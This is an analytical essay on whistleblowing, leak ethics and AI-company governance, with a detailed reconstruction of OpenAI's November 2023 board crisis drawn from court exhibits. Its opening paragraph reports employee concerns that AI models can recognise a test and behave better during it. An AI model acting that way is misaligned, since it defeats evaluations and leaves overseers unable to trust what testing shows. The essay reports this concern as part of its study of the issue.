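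On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Axios had conducted more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some of those people thought humans could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new models. They singled out the danger that models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

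These interviews are good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies but poor evidence of how common each view is, because frightened or angry people have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think things are going well. An open letter is more useful for a count. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

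People who spoke openly may also have achieved more than the anonymous sources did. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Both companies were also disclosing new security incidents at the time, so Coxon's resignation was at most one of several causes. Readers could at least judge his motives and expertise, which they can't do with an unnamed source.

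### Telling a whistleblower from a faction

A leak can expose a danger and also help one side of an internal dispute, so examining the disclosure is more useful than looking for a pure motive. Five questions help with that examination.

- **Public interest:** would people outside the organisation be in danger, or be deceived, if they never learned this?
- **Accuracy:** can anyone check the claim against documents, tests or later events?
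- **Completeness:** did the source hold back something that would change what the disclosure means?
- **Internal channels:** did the source first tell someone inside who could fix the problem, or have a good reason not to?
- **Personal gain:** does the source stand to win money, a job or a power struggle?

| Disclosure | Public interest | Accuracy | Completeness | Internal channels | Personal gain |
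| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theranos staff on faulty blood tests | High | Inspectors confirmed the core | The company could answer but mostly threatened | Shultz wrote to Holmes first | None, and heavy legal bills |
| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI | High | The later breach supports them | Includes the executives' reply | Staff warned executives months earlier | None known |
| Slack messages about Brockman | Moderate | Readers can check the wording | Unknown, since the source chose the messages | Staff had already objected inside | Possible influence over company policy |
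| Interviews about unreleased models | High | Outsiders cannot test the models | No count of staff who disagree | Staff were already debating it | Those with shares could lose money |
| Keyworth on Hewlett-Packard's strategy | Low | Apparently accurate | Partial | No sign that he asked permission | Perhaps goodwill with reporters |
| A source's claim that researchers "neutered" OpenAI | Low | An opinion, so hard to check | Omits OpenAI's reasons | Not relevant to an outsider | Possible advantage in negotiations |

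Curi's article attributes the "neutered" remark to a source close to the Trump administration. The remark favours fewer restrictions on AI, and it does badly on these questions. The Associated Press's rule that anonymous material must be information rather than opinion would exclude it. Curi did balance it with a comment from a White House official, who called OpenAI an incredible partner.

The table does not show that people who want caution leak more honourably. A researcher might run a model 10,000 times, get one alarming conversation, and send it to a reporter without mentioning the other 9,999. She might never have told the safety team, and she might be raising money for a company that sells safety tests. Her leak would be accurate and its subject would matter to the public, but it would fail on completeness, internal channels and personal gain.

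Suppose a safety committee halts a model that helps hospitals detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An engineer discovers that someone falsified the test the committee relied on. He tells the committee and then the board, and both ignore him, so he gives a reporter the whole test file. He wants the halt lifted, and he is a whistleblower by all of these standards.

Personal gain deserves the least weight of the five because a greedy source can hand over a genuine document. American securities law relies on this. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Completeness matters far more, as the example of the ten documents shows, but the standard has to be reasonable. An employee can rarely copy everything, and should not publish instructions for an attack just to be complete.

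Internal channels can also be useless or dangerous when the person who receives complaints is causing the problem. Shultz's email to Holmes fixed nothing and alerted the company to a critic. A source with good reason to expect the same result could fairly go straight to a regulator.

### What the law protects

American law protects reports to the government much better than it protects leaks to the press. No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that most protections cover reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct, and that state laws are patchy. Someone who reports a dangerous AI model may therefore be unprotected, because building one may break no law.

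California partly filled the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

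An employee who expects a model to injure 20 people therefore falls below the threshold, unless the company has also broken the act or some other law. The list of recipients doesn't include reporters or outside evaluators. The three OpenAI researchers probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, but it isn't clear that the law would cover what they told METR or Redwood, even if everything they discussed was a grave danger.

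SB 53 helps employees prove retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That matters because companies nearly always have another explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

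SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies as well as listed ones. An AI company could break it with a severance contract that bans all contact with regulators. But the rule covers only securities violations, such as lying to investors about a model's safety, and does not protect staff who talk to a newspaper.

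The courts have enforced that limit quite strictly. Boeing fired two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about the company's financial controls. In their case, a federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main whistleblower law for listed companies, does not protect leaks to the media. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that the stronger remedies of a later law, the Dodd-Frank Act, cover only people who have reported to the SEC.

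Publicity has sometimes helped employees where the law did not. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI reversed the policy after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The reversal made it easier for other employees to speak.

Congress is considering broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that used nearly the same text but also covered contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. All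 three were still proposals in August, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report.

Grassley's bill, as introduced, covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. An engineer who gave the same evidence to a reporter would still take a serious risk, while communications staff who brief that reporter at the chief executive's direction take almost none.

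## OpenAI in November 2023, step by step

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. Reporters covering those days relied mostly on unnamed sources. Outsiders can now check much of what those sources said against private messages and sworn testimony, which lawyers on both sides made public in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

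That evidence has a slant of its own. GeekWire went through more than 200 of the court documents and notes that the batch released in January 2026 was a partial record, which Musk's side had selected to support his claims. (Times below are Californian. Some exhibits seem to carry UTC stamps, eight hours ahead, which can put a message on the wrong day.)

### Six directors and a 52-page memo

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that autumn. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. A majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. That took four votes, so all four of the others had to agree.

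Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left in 2023. When he raised his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

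Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had believed her account of several incidents without asking the other people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo listed suggested witnesses, but he did not know whether any director had spoken to them. According to Field and Lopatto in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner testified that the board did not ask Altman or Brockman for their side or pull their personnel files. Like readers of a selective leak, the directors had therefore seen only part of the evidence, though they could have asked for the rest.

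They also had evidence of their own. In her deposition, which Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, excerpts, McCauley agreed that six matters had counted against Altman:

- He had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
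- He had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without that safety board's review.
- He had not told them before ChatGPT's release. Toner and McCauley found out from screenshots on Twitter.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had falsely claimed that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

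On 16 November the four directors signed the dismissal and named Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening. Lawler reports that Toner later said on a podcast that they had worked in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected the plan. Sutskever gave a similar reason for leaving Altman off the memo. No reporter had the story before the board announced it, but the secrecy also left Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, with only minutes of warning, and most of the staff with none.

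### Friday 17 November: the board's one sentence

Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman on a video call at noon. According to Lopatto and Field, Altman testified that the directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain why. He said he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop.

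The post said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. At a staff meeting that afternoon, someone asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a coup or a hostile takeover, and he said it was not. The exchange soon reached the press. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sutskever was at the centre of the dismissal and that the two camps disagreed about profit and speed. She wrote that one person on Altman's side called it a coup, while another source thought it was the right move.

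Brockman, who had lost his board seat but could have kept his job, resigned and posted a minute-by-minute account on X under his own name. "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did," he wrote. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) put that line in its headline. The account was specific, and the exhibits confirm at least one awkward detail, that Murati had known since the night before. It was also the only detailed account anyone had, as the directors could have given their own version on Friday night but did not.

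By Saturday, Fortune (2023) was linking to articles that compared Altman's dismissal with Apple's removal of Steve Jobs, described Sutskever's worries about rogue AI and explained why Microsoft held "the trump cards". Three senior researchers had resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

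### Saturday 18 November: two memos and a deadline

On Saturday morning, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios obtained the memo and published it within hours.

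Lightcap's memo helped Altman a good deal, because in it a senior executive ruled out the worst explanations. But Lightcap was not a director, and by Sunday he was pushing for the directors to resign. His reassurance about safety is also hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony, since four of her six matters concerned safety reviews or safety expertise. He may have meant that the board objected to what Altman had told it about the reviews, not to the reviews themselves, but few people reading the memo that Saturday could have drawn that distinction.

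Private talks about Altman's return had already begun. Texts quoted by GeekWire show that Nadella tried to reach Altman at 7:42 that morning. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to ring afterwards and said he had an idea. Altman told The Verge later that month that some of the directors had called him on Saturday morning to ask if he would discuss coming back.

The press learned of the investors' efforts first. Forbes reported that OpenAI's backers were planning to get Altman reinstated, and a source said the plan involved a revolt by senior researchers, a threat by Microsoft to withhold computing credits, and possibly a lawsuit. Bloomberg and The Information named Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital as investors who wanted him back. Thrive had been about to lead a tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares at a company valuation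 of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

On Saturday evening The Verge reported that the board was talking with Altman about his return. Citing "a source close to Altman", it added that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had then wavered, missing a 5 pm deadline after which many staff were ready to quit. The attribution was unusually informative because it showed which side the claim came from, but many articles that repeated the claim left the attribution out.

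Employees who read that the directors had already agreed to resign had little reason to support them openly. Altman posted that he loved his team, and hundreds of employees replied publicly with heart emojis, where colleagues and reporters could count them.

At 8:25 pm Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". Microsoft had its alternative ready a full day before the board chose a new chief executive, though no reporter knew that yet.

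Over the weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that it fell through because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had proposed it. The Information reported the approach on Monday, and his testimony later confirmed the main points.

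### Sunday 19 November: the talks fail

At 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, Microsoft's communications chief, offering a timeline and Microsoft's "best understanding" of events. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the opening. Nadella, Smith and two other colleagues were on the email. Scott traced the dismissal to Sutskever, who he believed resented both the competition between research and products for computing power and Pachocki's rise at his own expense. Scott also thought the directors were too inexperienced to foresee what would follow.

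Scott had not been in the boardroom, and Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation from the board, so Microsoft's best understanding probably came from Altman's side or from OpenAI executives. The account was a serious attempt to explain events to a colleague, and parts of it may be right. But it centered on one man's wounded pride, and the directors had given the person who would deal with reporters no other explanation.

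Around midday Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices for talks. Altman posted a photo of himself wearing a visitor's badge and joked that it was the first and last time he would wear one. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, Lightcap and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon were pressing the board to resign. Its unnamed sources also said that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but refused to do so officially, and were vetting possible successors.

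The 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged around this time give the best view of what was happening inside OpenAI. Field describes them in detail in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work and that they needed a plan B. By then Murati, whom the board had appointed to replace Altman, had rehired him, and she said D'Angelo knew.

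Later Altman asked Murati to indicate whether things were going well, because "satya and others" were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she answered. "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange became a popular internet joke during the trial. Murati told him that the directors had taken her through all their reasons and were convinced he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why, then, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". She replied that they wanted someone new, a "rando twitch guy", in place that night.

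Field puts these messages at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That is probably UTC, which would make it 6:30 on Sunday evening in California. By 2:30 am in California, the board had already announced its choice of Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, so Murati would not have described his appointment as a plan for later that night.

When the board announced Shear, it also told staff that it "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Reporters had the message the same night. It added a little to Friday's sentence but still gave no example of Altman's lack of transparency. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on the message.

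Shortly before midnight Nadella announced on X that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

### Monday 20 November: a job offer and a staff letter

Many people woke up to the news that "OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now work for Microsoft," as Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*. But Warren reported at The Verge, citing several sources, that Microsoft's staff directory still listed Altman as an OpenAI guest, not as an employee. A headline from 9:33 that morning, preserved alongside The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, said investors still hoped he would return if the board resigned.

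Warren and The Information were closer to the truth. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", though better than losing it to a competitor, and Microsoft put the cost at about $25 billion. Nadella probably meant the announcement as a sincere fallback, but it also worked immediately as a threat, because employees could now leave OpenAI together without losing their income. The directors had to take it seriously whether or not Altman ever started the job.

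Early on Monday, reporters published a letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned. Around 500 people had signed when it first appeared, and 745 of about 770 (97%) eventually did, though Field reports more than 750. Murati's name came first. The employees complained about how the board had dismissed Altman and that it had replaced Murati, and wrote that the directors had shown they were not competent to oversee OpenAI.

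In private messages, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The final text complains about Shear's appointment, so it must have come after that, and the employees evidently finished or revised it overnight. Altman, whom the letter was meant to restore, therefore knew about it before the public did, though this doesn't make the signatures insincere.

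The employees also wrote in the letter that the directors had said in a private meeting that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Coming from frightened employees, the quotation made the directors sound indifferent to their jobs. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner had said something to that effect, perhaps even more directly. He testified that she was answering executives who had just told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. A nonprofit whose duty is to humanity could in principle be right to let its company fail. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, though he did not think these qualified.

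Sutskever signed the letter and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He said in his deposition that he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Heath reports that Sutskever's vested stake was worth about $4 billion, but Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing it.

Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked, "For real this time?", she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed. She also asked Nadella to make a public statement soon supporting the whole team, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, or Musk).

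Nadella gave several interviews that day and left open the possibility of Altman returning to OpenAI. He told Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later testified that he had been trying to reassure customers who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, took the remark as a claim of total control and called it "terrifying", Robertson and colleagues report.

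Much of the pressure on the board was public by this point. *X has been indispensable in the OpenAI saga* (Meyer, 2023) credits the site with carrying the news, and employees were repeatedly posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people" there. Shear, the chief executive the board had chosen on Sunday, also used the site. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Bloomberg reported the next day, from unnamed sources, that Shear was ready to leave if the board would not document its reasons. If so, even he did not have a full explanation.

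### Tuesday 21 November: choosing the new directors

On Tuesday, Altman, Nadella, Scott and Smith discussed possible directors in a group text. Microsoft had no seat on the board and had said it did not want one. But when Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella wrote "No", and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire reported that a later, unredacted copy of the texts identified Scott's target as Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and a former Amazon director because of their ties to competitors. He added that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore it.

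Altman then proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, who would stay. Smith thought Summers "too risky". Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. He was not dictating terms, but Microsoft's executives could comment on individual names in real time without the public knowing.

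OpenAI announced the settlement that night, already 22 November on the East Coast, as an "agreement in principle". Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Taylor and Summers joined it. Fortune (2023) described both newcomers as more investor-friendly. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation. In March 2024 the law firm that carried it out concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

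At the trial, Musk's lawyer used texts between Altman, Nadella and Taylor from the weekend after the dismissal to question whether the nonprofit's board can really fire executives, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

### Was the board negotiating Altman's return?

Reports that weekend contained two claims that are easy to confuse: that directors were discussing Altman's return, and that they had agreed in principle to resign.

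The first claim is almost certainly true. Altman was on a board call early on Saturday, according to a text he sent at the time, and he testified that he had calls with directors about coming back. He also described D'Angelo's attempt to find a "configuration" in a private message to Murati, who was in touch with the directors herself and could have caught him in a lie. She did not dispute his complaint that the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. All of this evidence comes from Altman, which weakens it, but he had no obvious reason to invent it in private texts at the time.

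The second claim has much less support. On Saturday it came from a source close to Altman, and on Sunday from people whose side readers could not identify. Asked under oath when the board had agreed to resign and restore Altman, Sutskever answered "later in the week". The directors spent part of the weekend considering Anthropic's leaders and other outsiders for Altman's job, and on Sunday they told staff that they stood by their decision to fire him. Scott's "For real this time?" suggests that people at Microsoft had already heard that a resignation was close and had learned to doubt it.

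The directors may have said they would leave once they found successors they trusted, which would fit the report that they were vetting candidates. A source on Altman's side could honestly call this an agreement to resign, even though a director could honestly deny that there was one. The four directors also disagreed about terms whenever they met Altman, so they may have sent him different messages, and D'Angelo or another director may have gone further in conversation than the rest of the board would have accepted.

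The difference affected how the directors looked. It is fairly ordinary for a board to negotiate over its successors, but readers got the impression that this one had agreed to resign and then changed its mind, which made it look weak and unreliable. When Shear's appointment came on Sunday night, it looked like a broken promise.

On the podcast in 2024, Toner objected that people inside the company had heard there were only two possibilities: Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing, or the destruction of OpenAI. The settlement was neither, since Altman had to accept keeping D'Angelo on the board, an investigation and the loss of his own board seat. But Murati also testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", so the warning about OpenAI's destruction had some basis.

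### Why the directors said so little

Before the vote, the directors kept quiet because they thought Altman would stop them. That reason no longer applied after noon on Friday, but they had another reason to stay quiet, because much of their evidence had come from Murati. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey reported in March 2025 that they felt unable to reveal this. Doing so would have exposed the person they had just put in charge while she faced a staff that wanted Altman back.

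Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor in its decision. The directors were waiting for Murati to vouch for them. According to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and did not see that she had a pivotal role in legitimising it herself.

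Murati gave a different account, testifying that her concerns about Altman were "completely management related" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. After The New York Times described her role in March 2024, she said its sources were former directors who wanted to make her a scapegoat, according to The Decoder (2024). She said she had told the board only what she had already told Altman. A list of complaints she wrote in September 2022, apparently for Altman, supports that claim but does not explain why she also gave Sutskever screenshots of other people's messages. Toner also testified that what Murati and Sutskever reported had materially advanced the board's concerns.

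The directors also faced legal pressure. Toner said a company lawyer warned her that the directors could be in breach of their duties if OpenAI fell apart, which she regarded as an attempt at intimidation (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Altman could have sued if they had publicly accused him of dishonesty, though it is unclear how much that worried them. Altman wondered in a text to Murati whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

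Altman has consistently presented himself as uninformed about what was happening. He testified that he was completely shocked and "in this like fog of war", and that people were quitting while he sat in Brockman's house trying to work out how to stabilise the company. He was angry about having to "clean up a mess I didn't make". He said he was tempted by a quieter life at Microsoft but returned because he cared about the mission and the people. He regretted "the misunderstandings" with the board and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

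His texts fit parts of this account. He offered to walk away if that would help, and he clearly did not know on Sunday evening what the directors were about to do. But he was also involved in events. By then he had a Microsoft subsidiary to fall back on and could discuss the timing of a staff letter, and the interim chief executive was reporting to him on the board's mood.

### Four stories and who gained from them

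With so little from the directors, other people supplied the explanation. Four versions spread during the week.

| Story | Who told it | Who stood to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coup | A source on Altman's side, and commentators who read Brockman's account that way | Altman and Brockman, because it made a lawful vote look illegitimate |
| An ideological faction | Investors, above all Vinod Khosla | Investors and others who wanted OpenAI to sell products faster |
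| An incompetent board | The staff letter, and Microsoft's executives in private | Anyone who wanted different directors, including Microsoft |
| A secret breakthrough | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | Hard to say, though it flattered OpenAI's research |

A majority of the directors used a power the bylaws gave them, so "coup" is the wrong word for Altman's removal. The word caught on because the board had acted as plotters do, meeting in secret and firing him without a hearing.

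Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Toner and McCauley did have ties to it. The directors' willingness to consider a merger with Anthropic also suggests that some of them cared more about who built advanced AI than about OpenAI's survival as a company. But blaming effective altruism let people ignore the specific accusations. Toner's views on philanthropy had no bearing on whether the safety board had approved all three enhancements to GPT-4.

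The claim that the board was incompetent has the best support, some of it from the directors' own side. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Nadella called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city". People often used this claim to settle whether the directors had been right about Altman, even though a board can handle a justified dismissal badly.

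Reuters published the fourth story on 22 November, after the settlement. It reported that, before the dismissal, researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery connected to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received one and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed.

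The Q* project was probably real, but it probably had nothing to do with the dismissal. None of the six matters in McCauley's deposition concerns a breakthrough, and neither do the grievances in Scott's email. Readers who already believed that the directors were frightened of a dangerous machine assumed that Q* was that machine.

### Which leaks have a known source

Reporters published several confidential documents that week. The documents are clearly authentic, but it is much less clear who passed them on or why.

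| Disclosure | What is documented | What remains an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightcap's memo | Axios had the text | That an executive wanted it published |
| The claim that directors had agreed to resign | The Verge attributed it to a source close to Altman | That Altman knew of or approved it |
| The board's Sunday message | Reporters quoted it, and it is now an exhibit | That an opponent of the board passed it on |
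| Scott's explanation of the dismissal | He sent it to Microsoft's communications chief | That Microsoft gave reporters the same version |
| Murati's role, in March 2024 | The New York Times published it | That former directors were the source, as Murati alleged |

A memo sent to hundreds of employees can reach a reporter without anyone planning it, and Lightcap must have known that. His memo falls in the grey area Pozen described between a plant and an unauthorised leak, especially because OpenAI's executives and directors were on opposite sides for most of the weekend.

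Murati's texts with Altman and with Nadella, as Field quotes them, show people coordinating a resignation threat, a rehiring and a public statement, all aimed at the same directors within about two days. They contain no instruction to brief a reporter. Scott's email shows that Microsoft was preparing what it would tell the press, as any large company would when its partner was in the headlines. These documents would look much the same whether there was an organised leak campaign or a few dozen upset people had each phoned a reporter they knew, though someone who already suspects a campaign will read them as proof of one.

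## How much the press mattered at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors reversed their dismissal of Altman after four days of hostile coverage. During those days they also faced a staff revolt, an offer from Microsoft to hire everyone, and the possible collapse of a share sale that would have made many employees rich. They also made serious mistakes. Each of these could explain the reversal, but each would lead us to expect different outcomes in similar cases.

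| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press pressure | The directors give ground as bad coverage builds up | They hold firm in the middle of it |
| Staff equity | Employees with the most to sell push hardest | Employees with little to sell push just as hard |
| Microsoft's offer | The directors give in soon after staff have somewhere to go | Staff would have refused to go, and the directors knew it |
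| Loyalty to Altman | Staff act early and at their own expense | Signers who privately wanted him gone |
| Fear of retaliation | Staff sign late, once a missing name stands out | Equal support in a secret ballot |
| The board's mistakes | Opposition softens when people hear the reasons | People hear the reasons and still want Altman back |

### What the timing shows

By Sunday evening the directors had been through two days of bad press, including the claim that they had already agreed to resign, but it was not enough to change their minds. They hired Emmett Shear and told staff that they stood by their decision.

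Between then and Tuesday night, Microsoft publicly offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, almost all the staff signed the letter, and Sutskever changed sides. Without Altman and Brockman the board had only four members, so the other three still had a majority without Sutskever, but they gave in too. The most likely reason is the one Sutskever gave for himself, that the company was about to fall apart.

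The directors had wavered earlier, though. Altman says some of them phoned him on Saturday morning to ask about his return. Most of the leaks came after that call, but Brockman's public account and the resignations of three senior researchers came before it.

Some of the coverage probably came from a deliberate campaign. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman had spent the weekend planning his return with help from Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. This is stronger evidence of a campaign than anything in the private texts, but it doesn't show that the campaign worked.

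The share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in danger from Friday until the settlement, so it can't explain why the directors refused on Sunday and agreed on Tuesday. It may well explain why so many employees were ready to act, though the evidence for that is mixed. Only about 25 of some 770 employees did not sign the letter. OpenAI had been hiring quickly, so probably far more than 25 people had little equity to sell, and most of them must have signed too. A list matching signatures to shareholdings would be a better test, but nobody has published one.

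Microsoft's offer is the explanation that best fits the timing, since the directors gave in within two days of it, but many employees may not have wanted to go. Business Insider later reported that staff strongly disliked the idea of working for Microsoft, although at least one employee publicly disputed this. The letter also committed nobody to leaving, since it said only that the signers might. The threat could still have worked as a bluff, because a director who saw just a 30% chance that most of the staff would leave had to consider what would remain of OpenAI if they did.

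The letter doesn't show who signed out of loyalty and who signed out of fear. About 500 people had signed when it first appeared, and about 245 signed later, when a missing name would have been easier to notice. Some of those 245 may have been asleep or undecided on Sunday night, and others may have been protecting their careers. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If the reports were true, those calls could have rallied staff without help from the press.

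The directors' mistakes made all of this easier. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The New York Times reported that Altman assured the directors on Friday that he would support an interim chief executive, then changed his mind within hours. His assurance might be why the directors had no plan for a fight. Two other technology executives reportedly turned down the top job before Shear took it. Toner put much of the blame on Murati. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and, as Field quotes her, "didn't realize that she was the wind".

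Murati's reaction is weak evidence that a proper explanation might not have saved the decision. On Sunday the directors took her through all their reasons, and she still told Altman that she was hoping Nadella could "help undo this". But she had supplied many of those reasons herself, and several hundred engineers hearing them for the first time on Friday afternoon might have responded differently.

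The directors' silence and Murati's change of sides probably gave Altman the chance to return, and the threat that everyone would leave probably ended the dispute. The press made both more effective. With much less coverage, Altman would probably still have returned, though perhaps more slowly and on terms better for the directors.

### How coverage may have helped people act together

In the reputational cost model, the press pressures a director by spreading the news and making people think worse of the director. At OpenAI, the press may also have changed what staff and investors were willing to do.

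Suppose an employee is deciding whether to sign the letter. If it succeeds, she gains 10 points, because she gets back the chief executive she wants and the share sale goes ahead. If it fails, she loses 20, because her new managers will remember who signed. If *q* is the probability of success, signing is worthwhile when 10*q* is greater than 20(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above two-thirds. On Friday night she puts *q* at 40%, so she would not sign. On Saturday she reads that large investors want Altman back and that the directors have agreed in principle to resign. She raises *q* to 75% and becomes willing to sign.

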